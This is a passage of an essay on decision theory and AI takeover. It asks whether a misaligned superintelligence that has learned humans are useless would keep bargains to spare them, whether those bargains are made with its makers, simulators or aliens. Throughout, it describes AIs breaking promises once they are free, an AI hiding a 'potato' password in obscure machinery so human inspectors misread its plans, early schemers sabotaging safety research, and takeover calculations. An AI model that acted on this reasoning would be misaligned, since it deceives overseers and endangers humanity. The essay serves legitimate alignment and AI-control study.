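The race could affect humans in two ways. First, the AI and the payer might each commit to terms too early. With a prior of 0.2, the AI needs a reward of more than 20. Suppose the payer would pay 25, but the AI has already committed to refusing anything below 50, hoping for a better offer. There is no deal, so the AI's prospects are worth 19 instead of 20, and in the branch where humans turn out to be useless, they die because the AI held out for a higher reward.

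But an early commitment to always preserve humanity could save humans, and an AI that waits for the second survey won't make one. So a general rule of thinking longer before committing would protect humans from the first problem but might prevent a commitment that would have kept them alive.

### When the AI thinks of something new

In the cases so far, the AI learns which of several branches it is in, and its policy already specifies an action for each. Awareness growth is different because the AI comes to conceive of a possibility that its earlier beliefs didn't contain, so it can't have taken that possibility into account when it chose its policy. For example, it may never have considered that simulators might exist, or that a machine might do some job it had assumed only humans could do.

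In an article published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways an updateless agent could respond to discovering a possibility it hadn't considered. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps its plan. This is consistent, but it can be disastrous if the agent's prior left out something important. It may also be impossible, since the agent might discover a rule that prevents it from carrying out its plan.

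An open-minded updateless agent works out what prior it should have had at time 0 if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy it should have adopted at time 0 given that prior. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent revises its view of what might have happened but still gives weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out.

The article uses a version of Chicken to show how this works. Alice faces a predictor who moves first but knows exactly how she will respond to each move. She gets 0 if he swerves and she doesn't, −1 if he goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she would go straight whatever he did, he will foresee this and swerve, so she expects 0. If she would swerve on seeing him go straight, he will go straight and she will get −1. So her best policy is always to go straight.

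Now suppose another kind of predictor is crazy and goes straight whatever Alice does. If her prior gives him probability $r$, always going straight is worth $-10r$, because she crashes whenever she meets him. The policy of swerving when the other driver goes straight is worth −1 against either kind. She should therefore go straight if $r$ is below 0.1 and swerve if it is above.

Alice plans to go straight because she has never thought of crazy predictors. She is surprised to see the predictor going straight too, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. Suppose she decides she should have considered the two kinds of predictor equally likely from the start, an assumption the article calls unrealistic. Going straight is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so Alice swerves if she is open-minded, but if she is closed-minded she still goes straight and crashes if the predictor really is crazy.

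But a normal predictor can exploit this. He foresees that if he goes straight, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve. So he goes straight, and she gets −1. He would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

The article uses this example to show that an agent sometimes can't be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable, though both seem desirable. An agent is ex ante optimal if it follows the policy that is best by the prior it now thinks it should have had. It is unexploitable, roughly, if no one can gain by making it aware of something that leads it to do worse against them. Alice's best policy by her new prior is to swerve, but this makes her exploitable. The only unexploitable policy that fits her original plan is to go straight, which by her new prior is worth 4 less.

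Open-minded updatelessness has two versions. In the ex ante optimal version, the agent always switches to the best policy consistent with what it has already done. In the unexploitable version, it does the same unless switching would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy it accepted before. Macé and colleagues prefer the first version because they think the second puts too much weight on not being exploited. Alice's case supports them, since under the second version she would risk a crash with somebody crazy to avoid losing 1 to somebody cunning.

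### Demski's defence of changing the prior

Open-minded agents may also revise their priors without thinking of any new possibility. One of the three original authors explained in a comment under Demski's post that they had meant to include "philosophy", which might change how an agent thinks priors should be set. Demski develops this idea into a broader defence.

Demski imagines that people know exactly what humans value, can build a perfect updateless AI, and only need to choose its prior. They would like to give it their own prior but can't work out which of two candidates that is. The AI will be clever enough to find out. If it remains updateless about this question, it will forever act on a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, which could be catastrophic if one of them is bad enough. People would surely want it to learn which candidate was right and then use that one. Demski thinks every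 agent is in a similar position, because it is still working out which prior it should endorse.

Demski has an imaginary critic object that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its present branch only when it has a good reason, and that learning would mean ignoring that reason. He replies that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. The two look the same in textbook problems because those problems stipulate that the coin is fair. A real agent's prior came from somewhere and might be wrong.

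The critic also argues that an agent that changes its prior is unstable because it would want to rewrite itself to become fully updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents would want to stay as they are. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. The paper studies the conditions under which an agent keeps its properties over time, so its results may help the critic where those conditions hold. They don't address Demski's complaint that a stable agent could be stuck with a bad prior.

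The defence is persuasive for priors that nobody chose carefully. But it also lets the AI reopen its policy of preserving humanity whenever it changes its mind about what it should have believed, and it includes no exact criterion for when this is legitimate. Demski admits that he has only given reasons to think that some condition separates what an agent should update on from what it shouldn't.

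### Which new ideas would release the AI?

An AI that has found humans useless and then conceives of a new possibility isn't automatically free to stop sparing them. Suppose its prior was 0.2 for "useful" and 0.8 for "useless", and it now realizes that humans might one day build a rival AI that attacks it. It decides it should have given this third possibility, "dangerous", a probability of 0.3 from the start. Under a principle called reverse Bayesianism, it should keep the ratio between its old probabilities the same, which gives 0.14 for "useful" and 0.56 for "useless".

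The policy of sparing useless humans now has an expected gain of $0.14 \times 30 = 4.2$ and an expected loss of $0.56 \times 5 = 2.8$. Both are 30% smaller than before, so the gain still exceeds the loss and the policy still binds the AI. If the payer doesn't mind what the AI does to dangerous humans, the AI can make an exception for them but must still spare useless ones.

But a demanding payer can make the policy easier to overturn. Suppose the payer rewards only an AI that would spare humans in all three branches. The AI must then spare dangerous humans too. If it loses more than about 4.7 by sparing them, the whole policy has a negative value, and the AI is free to stop sparing useless humans as well.

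New ideas can also change the ratio between the old probabilities. Macé and colleagues note that several philosophers have raised this objection to reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the AI gave humans a 0.2 chance of being useful because it had never thought of a cheap machine that could do all their work. Once it thinks of one, it may conclude that its prior should have been 0.1, in which case the policy was never the best one and the AI can stop following it.

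By the time a new idea prompts the AI to revise its prior, it may already have learned that humans are useless, and it could easily let this knowledge influence its judgement of what it should have believed earlier. If it did, it would be updating on that evidence and describing it as a new idea. Open-minded updatelessness forbids this in principle, because the new prior has to be the right one for time 0, before the evidence came in. But Macé and colleagues deliberately leave open how an agent should set its priors, so the theory doesn't yet provide a way to check whether the AI has done this.

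### A new idea could also bind it

The reverse can happen too. Suppose the AI never considered that anyone might reward it for sparing useless humans. Its policy was to preserve humans only if they were useful, and it has just learned that they are not. Before acting, it considers for the first time that someone might reward it for sparing them anyway. An updating AI would disregard this possibility, because someone in the other branch can do nothing for it. A closed-minded updateless AI would carry on with its plan and stop sparing humans.

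An open-minded AI has to work out the probability $h$ that it should have assigned, at time 0, to such a payer existing if humans were useful. Sparing useless humans has an expected gain of $0.2 \times h \times 30 = 6h$ and an expected loss of 4, so the policy binds if $h$ is more than two thirds. If the reward were 300 instead of 30, an $h$ of about 7% would be enough. The AI would then have to start sparing humans for a reward it learned about only after it could no longer earn it.

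This works only if the payer's prediction takes account of the new idea. If the payer predicts all of the AI's future conduct, it will foresee that the AI would think of payers and then spare humans. But if it looks only at the AI's plan at time 0, it will see that the AI intends to stop sparing them. That payer would not reward the AI for sparing humans, so the AI has no reason to do it.

A later discovery can also lead an AI to preserve humanity only if humans are still alive, because an open-minded agent chooses among the policies that are still available. An AI that has already killed everyone can't preserve them, even if it later concludes that it should have. An AI that expects to have more ideas might therefore wait before doing anything irreversible, even if it has no further evidence to gather. How long it should wait is hard to say, since it can't list the possibilities it hasn't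 thought of. Macé and colleagues note that their framework would need to be extended to represent an agent's expectations about its own future awareness.

Other people could try to influence the AI's policy through what they tell it. Someone who wanted humans to survive might tell it about agents it had never considered that would reward it for preserving humanity, and a rival who wanted humanity's land might tell it about dangerous humans. In the ex ante optimal version, the effect of this information depends on whether the AI endorses the resulting prior, regardless of the speaker's motives.

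The unexploitable version could treat the two speakers differently. Suppose both approach the AI only after it has found humans useless. If it listens to the first, who argues for sparing humans, it ends up with −5 instead of 0. That counts as being exploited, so it should ignore the suggestion. If it listens to the second, who argues against sparing them, it ends up with 0 instead of −5 and hasn't been exploited. It would therefore be easy to talk this AI out of sparing humans, but hard to persuade it to spare them.

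Those who would reward an AI for preserving humanity might prefer it to be closed-minded. Macé and colleagues say an open-minded agent might make itself closed-minded partly because others may respond differently to the two kinds of agent. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier to predict. If someone would reward only an AI that couldn't later reason its way out of the policy, the AI might do best to become closed-minded on this one subject and stay open-minded on others.

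### When the AI works it out instead of seeing it

An AI might discover that preserving humanity doesn't pay without observing anything new. Suppose it has complete records of what humans can do, what they consume and what its own machines could do in their place. These records are enough to determine whether humans are useful, but the calculation will take a month. Until then, the AI gives humans a 0.2 chance of being useful, just as a person might give even odds that the trillionth digit of pi is odd. When the calculation finishes, the AI learns that humans are useless.

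A mind with unlimited computing power would have known this immediately, but every real agent has to think before it knows what follows from its data. While it thinks, it assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its conclusions change those probabilities as seeing a coin land would. In this sense, thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that doesn't update on its observations but acts on its latest calculations is only partly updateless.

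Soto and Demski both describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Before anybody calculates the digit, agreeing to pay looks as good as it did with the coin. Afterwards, the agent may find it harder to care about the other branch, because the digit, unlike the coin, could never have come out differently. Similarly, an AI that has finished its month's calculation knows that the branch in which humans are useful and somebody rewards it was never possible.

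It isn't clear what it means to say that someone would have rewarded the AI in an impossible world. Soares lists how to reason about such cases among the missing pieces of the theory he favours. Even so, the argument from the AI's earlier beliefs has some force. Before the AI did the calculation, "always preserve" was the better policy, and it had no way of telling that one of the branches was impossible. If it faced many such questions, and a fifth of them turned out in humanity's favour, it would earn more in total by always preserving.

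However, an agent can't be updateless about all its calculations. To find the best policy, it has to multiply probabilities by payoffs, and the result is also something it learns by thinking. An agent that went back to a point before it knew any arithmetic, the last point listed in the "Paul" passage, couldn't choose a policy at all.

One commenter under Soto's post suggested that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. The agent could then always act on what it had worked out. It would lose money to a predictor who used digits of pi, but the commenter thought such predictors would be rare.

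Soto answered that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. The first problem arises here because the AI could learn that humans are useless either by watching them for a year or by running a sufficiently detailed simulation for a month. Under the proposed rule, it would have to keep its policy if it watched them but could drop it if it ran the simulation, even though it would learn the same thing. If it wanted to be free of the policy, it could run the simulation before observing them.

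A payer who foresaw this wouldn't reward the AI, so the AI might do better by never doing the calculation, just as an updating AI might do better by never studying humans. A rule meant to let the AI think freely would then give it a reason to avoid the calculation.

Some calculations ought to reopen the policy even for an AI that is very strict about its prior. Suppose it adopted "always preserve" because it took the reward to be 30, and later finds that it added up the payments wrongly and the reward is only 15. Under the same prior of 0.2, the expected gain was always 3, less than the expected loss of 4. The AI can stop sparing humans without changing its mind about how likely they were to be useful, because its prior never supported the policy. An AI that finds the opposite mistake, that a reward it took to be 15 is really 30, should start sparing any useless humans who remain.

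## Could a bargain with its makers bind the AI?

The payer in the running example could be anyone able to predict the AI. The most obvious candidates are its makers, who decide whether to build it, release it or give it power. The AI can't do much for its goals while locked in a laboratory, so its makers could offer to release it if it promises to leave humans alive with the resources they need.

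This bargain would put the AI in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker. By the time it has to keep its promise, it is already free. It made the promise in exchange for that freedom, so discovering that humans are useless wouldn't release it from the promise. An updating AI would still break the promise once nobody could stop it, since keeping it would then only use up resources. An updateless AI might keep it, if AIs with a policy of breaking such promises are less likely to be freed.

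Soares argued in his 2022 essay that even an updateless AI would break the promise, because of how humans would probably decide whether to release it.

### A rock marked "cooperate"

In Soares's variation on Newcomb's problem, an entity called Omicron fills both boxes no matter what the agent will choose. An agent that takes one box in the original problem takes both here, because it would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind.

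He makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives typical prison terms. If both stay silent, they get two years each, and if both inform, they get three. If only one informs, the informer gets one year and the other gets four.

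A rock with "cooperate" written on it always stays silent. If it replaces one of the prisoners, the other gets one year by informing on it and two by staying silent. Nothing he does, or would do, affects the rock, so an updateless prisoner informs on it.

The prisoner would have a reason to stay silent with a rock if other players cared how he treated it. In Soares's example, 10% of the opponents an agent might face are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and a rock. Under the prison terms above, a prisoner who always cooperates, by staying silent, gets two years whomever he meets. One who informs on rocks gets one year when he meets a rock and three otherwise, since the other players will inform on him and he may as well inform on them. That averages 2.8 years, so he does better to stay silent even with rocks.

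Soares thinks that makers who release an AI without knowing what it will do are like rocks, because their choice doesn't depend on what it will actually do. Suppose they look at its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will give humanity half the universe. On average, that is worth a quarter of the universe to them. This seems better than what they expect from the next AI somebody builds, so they release it.

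Much later, when it is far more intelligent, the AI considers whether the humans would still have released it if it had been going to betray them. It sees that they would have, because many treacherous AIs would have looked the same to them, and they would have released any of those for the same reason. Being treacherous therefore doesn't make the AI less likely to be free, and keeping the humans' half doubles its resources.

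Soares accepts that humans would probably still approve of well-meaning AIs more often than treacherous ones. But he says the AI instead needs to know whether its makers would have kept this particular AI locked up if it had been going to break this promise.

### How large a share would it give up?

Suppose the makers release the AI with probability $r_1$ if it will honour the bargain and $r_0$ if it won't. It has promised them a share $f$ of the resources it will control. It values resources in proportion to their quantity and gets nothing if it stays locked up. Counting all the resources as 1, a policy of honouring the bargain is worth $r_1(1-f)$ to the AI, and a policy of breaking it is worth $r_0$. Honouring it is better when

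$$f < 1 - \frac{r_0}{r_1}.$$

| Chance of release if it will honour the bargain | Chance of release if it will break it | Limit on the share it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1/6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 1/60 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The second row shows that caution alone doesn't help the makers get what they bargained for. If they halve the chance of release for both kinds of AI, the limit is still one sixth, because it depends only on the ratio between the two rates. To raise the limit, they have to get better at telling the two kinds apart.

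Pressure to release the AI quickly can reduce the share of resources its makers keep under a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's scenarios, a laboratory is negotiating with its AI while a reckless developer is two months away from building an AI that would wipe out humanity. If the laboratory grows desperate and raises its chance of releasing a treacherous AI from 0.5 to 0.59, it can expect to keep only a sixtieth of the resources instead of a sixth.

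The AI may also have some chance of getting out later without a deal, perhaps because a less careful person takes over. If staying locked up is worth a fifth as much to it as being free with all the resources, the limit in the first row falls from about 16.7% to 13.3%.

An updating AI makes the same comparison if it has a chance to bind itself before its makers examine it.

### What the AI learns about its makers

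The AI Soares describes studies its makers after its release and only then decides what it owes them. An updateless agent can do this because its policy can depend on what it learns.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the makers will understand the AI's plans and release it only if it will hand over the promised share. There is a 50% chance that they will release it without understanding its plans, and a 40% chance that they will keep it locked up whatever it plans. These figures give the release rates of 0.6 for an AI that will hand over the share and 0.5 for one that won't. If the share is a tenth, always handing it over is worth $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ and never handing it over is worth 0.5. Handing it over only if the makers turn out to have understood the AI's plans is worth $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.59$.

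If the AI can tell afterwards which kind of makers it had, it should therefore give a share only to those who understood it. Humans then get their share in one release out of six, and the AI keeps everything in the other five. The limit of one sixth applies to an AI that can't tell and has to treat all makers alike.

Makers who understand the AI could change this by releasing it only if it would also have given humans their share when its makers were guessing, just as the players in Soares's example cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. Giving humans their share only when the makers understood would then be worth 0.5, while always giving it would still be worth 0.54. Humans would get their share even when the AI's makers had guessed. This works only if the makers were likely enough, by the AI's prior, to understand it well enough to check what it would do in both situations.

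### Why it is hard to check the promise

An AI that would gain from being trusted has a reason to make its plans easy to read. Soares thinks it has a stronger reason to make them only look easy to read, because it could then be released without keeping its side of the bargain.

He imagines an AI that adds extra machinery to an obscure part of its mind. Human inspectors understand most of the system and attribute the rest to its complexity. An alien superintelligence inspecting the same system sees that the AI cooperates only with those who can read its mind well enough to find a password, "potato". So the AI can honour its bargains with the alien and still cheat the humans.

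Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and a salesman wants $8,000 for a car he says works. The price is fair if you think he's at least 80% likely to be telling the truth. But if he can see that you know nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one, while still selling working cars to mechanics. Deciding that you badly need a car doesn't help you.

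Even if the young AI honestly wants to make a deal and finds a way to bind itself, its makers can't tell whether it has succeeded, is lying, or is mistaken about what it will do once it is much more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that few adults feel bound by promises they made when they were four. A sincere AI could similarly be wrong about whether its more capable successor will keep its promise.

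Yudkowsky and Soares think binding deals are possible in principle. Their institute studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The institute proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might make deals in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans can't make such a deal with an AI, because humans can't read its mind well enough to predict what the superintelligence it becomes will do.

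### Would makers who could check it need the bargain?

Soares also argues that makers able to verify such a bargain wouldn't need it. They would have to establish that the AI would treat them well because of a deal, which he thinks is more complicated than establishing that it would do so unconditionally. He suggests they could keep a superintelligence suspended on disk unless it wrote code for a second AI. They would have to be able to see that the second AI would turn 0.1% of the universe into paperclips and use the rest for what humans value. If the first superintelligence refused, they could try another.

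Soares's argument is strongest for deals over half the universe, because the makers would have to explain what they wanted done with their half. He imagines someone asking an AI for something as simple as diamonds and finding that the request needs a far more exact definition than English provides. Asking for a good future would be harder still. A preservation policy needs less explanation because humans who are left alone can work out for themselves what they value. The makers would still have to make sure the AI's idea of leaving humans alive matched theirs.

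Recognising an AI that keeps its promises is also a different skill from building one that shares human values. A bank can learn to identify reliable borrowers without learning how to make people reliable. Some people expect an AI that honours its promises to be much easier to find or create than one with human values. If they are right, a bargain could be useful even to makers who couldn't build an aligned AI.

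Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will be honourable in this way. The usual explanation for human honour is that our ancestors benefited from a reputation for keeping promises, and that it was easier for evolution to give them a dislike of cheating than to make them keep promises only when it benefited them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect training to give AIs the same dislike. If training did produce some liking for keeping promises, they think a superintelligence would probably satisfy it in a way that didn't help humans.

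This means the makers can't use a bargain to avoid having to understand AIs. But it doesn't refute the idea of a bargain if they can check one kind of promise and not another.

### Asking for less

Humanity could survive on a tiny fraction of what a superintelligence might control, so the makers could ask for very little. If they want only a millionth of the resources and would release an AI that will keep the bargain with probability 0.6, the probability that they would release one that won't has to be below 0.5999994. It seems easy for an inspection to make such a small difference.

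Soares considers an even smaller request, for a single star system, or about $10^{-24}$ of the resources in the reachable universe. He thinks the AI could still become confident enough that its makers' decision hadn't depended on its plans. He estimates that it would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, which it could get by studying how humans think or watching records of the makers looking in the wrong place.

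Soares is right that the AI should use whatever it finds out about its makers. If the records show exactly how they reached their decision, the relevant release rates are those for makers who reached it in that way, and these could easily be equal. But he imagines the AI devoting resources "on the order of magnitude of a star" to the question. If it used that much to avoid giving up a star, it would save nothing, unless it wanted the research for some other purpose. The smaller the share at stake, the fewer resources the AI should use to find out whether it owes it. If the records are poor, it might do better to hand over the share.

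The AI might also care less about each additional star. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, then with release rates of 0.6 and 0.5 it would honour a promise to give up as much as 11/36 of them, or about 31%, instead of a sixth. Soares agrees that it would be easier to get a star system from such an AI, though he still expects humans to get nothing. If the two release rates are equal, an AI that always prefers more resources to fewer won't give up anything, however little it cares about the last star.

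Better tools for inspecting AIs would help in all these cases. If the makers could cut the chance of releasing a treacherous AI from 0.5 to 0.3 without rejecting more of the honourable ones, they could ask for up to half the resources instead of a sixth. But they would have to judge what the AI will do once it is far more capable, and a tool that reveals only its present intentions might not be enough for that.

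### Deals with AIs that humans still control

Several researchers have proposed making deals earlier, with AIs that are not yet powerful enough to escape human control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it, perhaps one with quite different goals, so it may have little to lose by cooperating with humans.

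Under the main version of the proposal, the company donates to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI reveals that it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research, reports security weaknesses and doesn't try to take over. Most of the money stays invested until the world is stable and investigators with better tools can find out whether the AI kept the deal.

Here the AI does its part before humans do theirs, so it has to decide whether to trust them. It may have good reasons not to. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that humans routinely lie to AIs in tests and have a lot of control over what the AIs believe. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that in 2024 ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if users promised it $2,000, and some people promised this without intending to pay.

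Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies choose a particular phrase to mark messages in which they promise to be honest, and normally filter that phrase out of everyone else's messages. It also proposes compensating AIs that are harmed by helping humans, so that they won't regret helping. These measures could make human promises more believable, but they don't make the AI's promises more reliable.

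In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden estimates what it might take to stop an AI from attempting a takeover. Suppose humans sincerely offer it half of all future resources. There might be a 50% chance that they would honor the offer, and the AI might halve that probability because it can't be sure its evidence is genuine. It would then value the offer at 12.5% of future resources. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, this might be enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but not from one with a 50% chance.

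Finnveden is more hopeful about AIs that don't share one another's goals. An early AI may expect to get nothing if a later one takes over, so even an unreliable promise from humans could be its best option. He also calculated, very roughly, that a company could reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points if it promised 10% of its equity to AIs, but he warns against taking the figure at face value.

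Other proposals would give AIs property rights so that they have less to gain from violence. Redwood Research lists Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* among them. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips could earn money and buy them. If it stole them instead, humans might switch it off. This gives it a reason to obey the law as long as humans can enforce it and have something to sell.

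Property rights and Redwood Research's delayed payments would both stop giving an AI a reason to spare humans once it no longer needed human institutions. Redwood Research expects an AI to keep a deal partly because the AI will own a share of a future that humans control. An AI that can seize control of that future doesn't need to wait for its share. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to European colonists breaking treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, although they note that some colonists mostly kept their agreements.

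This isn't necessarily a flaw in Redwood Research's plan, which is meant to prevent a later AI from taking over in the first place. If an early AI exposed its own sabotage and helped humans build safer successors, it could help save humanity without a promise binding it or its successors.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more doubtful about buying a promise not to take over. Almost every copy of the AI would have to keep the promise whenever a takeover was possible, perhaps for a long time, and humans might not be able to check whether it had been kept until much later. The post favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, such as an immediate payment for evidence that the AI is misaligned. Because neither side owes anything afterwards, such a deal doesn't depend on humans staying in power, but it also doesn't commit the AI to preserving humanity.

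An updateless AI could keep a deal with its makers even after they lost the power to enforce it. Suppose the makers would offer the AI something it wanted only if they could tell that it would go on sparing humans after they could no longer punish it. If the offer was valuable enough as judged by the AI's prior, the AI would still have a reason to spare humans at that point. But the makers would have to know what a much more capable AI will do when nobody can stop it, and Soares thinks they can't know this.

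## Could simulators or other civilisations make preservation pay?

The makers have to predict an AI much more intelligent than they are, which is difficult. It would be easier for a civilisation at least as intelligent as the AI that wanted to reward it for preserving humanity. This might be a future civilisation that simulates newly built AIs, or an alien civilisation elsewhere in the universe. Nobody knows whether either exists, but an AI might spare humans because it can't rule them out.

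### A promise to an AI that nobody has built

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed a plan of this kind on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that wants only to finish a calculation to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it. He suggested that someone alive in 2007 could publicly promise what they would do if humanity built a friendly AI instead. In about 2050, they would ask the friendly AI to create the rogue AI that might have been, with the same goals and observations. They would let this copy finish its calculation if it rewrote itself to be friendly, but would shut it down before it finished if it tried to destroy humanity. The rogue AI of 2040 will have read the promise on the internet, and it can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

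A calculation is a convenient goal here because an AI that finishes one inside a simulation has still finished it, whereas an AI that wants paperclips might not count simulated ones.

*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on a blog about the idea, notes that Elga, a philosopher, discussed a similar case in 2004. In his story, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, in case he is the duplicate, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this. The blog also lists AIs that the promise wouldn't deter. One might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Another might have an axiom that its world is real, perhaps because its makers were sure that theirs was. The blog calls such AIs irrational, since AIs in this position would on average achieve more of their goals by taking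 seriously the possibility that they are simulated.

A commenter on LessWrong suggested that an AI could rewrite itself before looking at the outside world, so that it would never understand such promises. Another commenter worked out when this would help. Let $P_b$ be the AI's chance of finishing its calculation if it takes over the Earth, $P_g$ its chance if it behaves well, and $P_n$ the probability that it isn't in a simulation. An AI that can't understand the promises always takes over, so it succeeds with probability $P_b P_n$. The rewrite helps only if this is greater than $P_g$. If $P_b$ is 0.99 and $P_g$ is 0.9, the AI must be more than about 91% sure that it isn't in a simulation.

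Nick Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum describes it as a method of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward.

### Ten planets for one

The most detailed version of the plan is in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024). If humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and then settle much of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to spend a small fraction of their resources simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI just clever enough to take over its world. If computer simulations weren't good enough, he would use real planets surrounded by fake stars.

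When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it has to stop anyone building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave humans alone. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before rewriting its code, it gets at most a computer to run on.

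An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't tell at first that it isn't in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if it is real and earns it ten if it is in a simulation. If $s$ is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should spare Earth when

$$10s > 1 - s,$$

or when $s$ is above 1/11, about 9%.

The simulators can raise $s$ by running more simulations. Suppose humanity has only a 1% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, but would run 1,000 simulations if it succeeded. On average there are 10 simulated AIs for every 0.99 real ones, so an AI that can't tell which kind it is should be about 91% sure that it is in a simulation.

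Soares objected in the comments that the number of simulations makes no difference. He is right about an AI that values planets in proportion to their number. If humans succeed with probability $a$ and run $N$ simulations, each offering ten planets, a policy of sparing Earth gains the AI $10aN$ planets on average and gives up $1-a$, so only the total number of planets offered matters. One simulation offering 10,000 planets would give the AI the same incentive as 1,000 simulations offering ten each. Matolcsi agrees, but would still run many, because the first AI to take over may not reason like this. For example, an AI that mainly wants to survive has little use for extra planets but cares a lot about how likely it is to be in a simulation that somebody else can switch off.

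He would ask such an AI for more. If it handed power to a successor that shared human values, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it only spared humans, they would give it a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed humans unnecessarily, at most 25%.

The simulators' terms also determine what kind of preservation they get. Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give the AI two planets if it left some smaller population alive and free, or if it killed everybody but ran copies of their minds on a computer. This smaller reward slightly weakens the incentive to spare Earth. If running the copies takes almost no resources, sparing Earth is better than copying people only when $10s - (1-s) > 2s$, which raises the threshold from 1/11 to 1/9.

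Nelson's promise to pull the plug looks like a threat, and Soares thinks sensible agents ignore threats. Matolcsi tries to avoid making any. He rules out torture, would usually give even an uncooperative AI a computer to live on, and wants every AI he creates to be glad that it exists. This seems a good answer for a paperclip maximiser, which loses nothing by existing in a simulation and refusing the offer. It is less convincing for an AI that cares mainly about its own survival, since it would risk being switched off only because of what the simulators had done.

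### When the AI finds out that it is real

An AI's doubts about whether its world is real may not last. As the AI spreads through space, it becomes harder to believe that anyone would simulate so much of the universe. Suppose $s$, the probability that the AI is in a simulation, falls from 0.5 to 0.01. At first, sparing Earth has an expected gain of 5 planets and an expected loss of 0.5. Later, the expected gain is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.99. A causal AI that is still free to choose will then stop sparing humans, and so will any updating AI that cares only about its own world.

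This is why Matolcsi requires the AI to bind itself before it becomes much cleverer or better informed, so that it can no longer abandon its commitment by the time it is sure that it is real. An updating AI has a reason to accept these terms while $s$ is above 1/11, because the simulators will inspect the rewrite before they reward it. But making a commitment that all its successors will keep may be difficult, and Matolcsi would let the AI take as long as it needs. The longer it takes, the more likely it is to find evidence that it is real before it finishes.

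An updateless AI may not need to rewrite itself. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 under its prior. Suppose also that, in the real world, it loses 0.1 planets if it spares Earth until it learns that it is real, and 1 planet if it spares Earth permanently. The value of each policy depends on what the simulators reward.

| Policy | Value if simulators reward any AI that spares Earth while unsure | Value if they reward only an AI that would still spare Earth after learning it was real |
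|---|---|---|
| Never spare Earth | 0 | 0 |
| Spare Earth only while unsure | 4.95 | −0.05 |
| Always spare Earth | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the simulators care only about what the AI does while it is unsure, an updateless AI will stop sparing Earth when it learns the truth, just as an updating AI would. If they care about what it would do afterwards, an updateless AI will keep sparing Earth, even if it has never modified its own code. An updating AI can get the 4.5 in the last column only if it commits itself to sparing Earth before it learns the truth.

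Matolcsi's simulators want a permanent commitment to sparing humans, so an updateless AI would keep it without rewriting itself, as long as the simulators could see that it would. They might still require a rewrite because it is easier to check. The AI would then rewrite itself to get the reward, though it would have spared humans without doing so.

The simulators could also test an AI by giving it strong but false evidence that it was real. If they did this often, a real AI that saw the same evidence couldn't be sure it was real, so even an updating AI might go on sparing Earth. Matolcsi considers a similar trick, in which the simulators tamper with the AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chance of solving alignment. A real AI that arrived at a very low estimate would then have to consider whether its own reasoning had been tampered with. He isn't sure that this would be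 ethical. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that the AI is probably in a test with an unknown number of simulated levels, so an AI that discovered one level was simulated still wouldn't know whether there were more.

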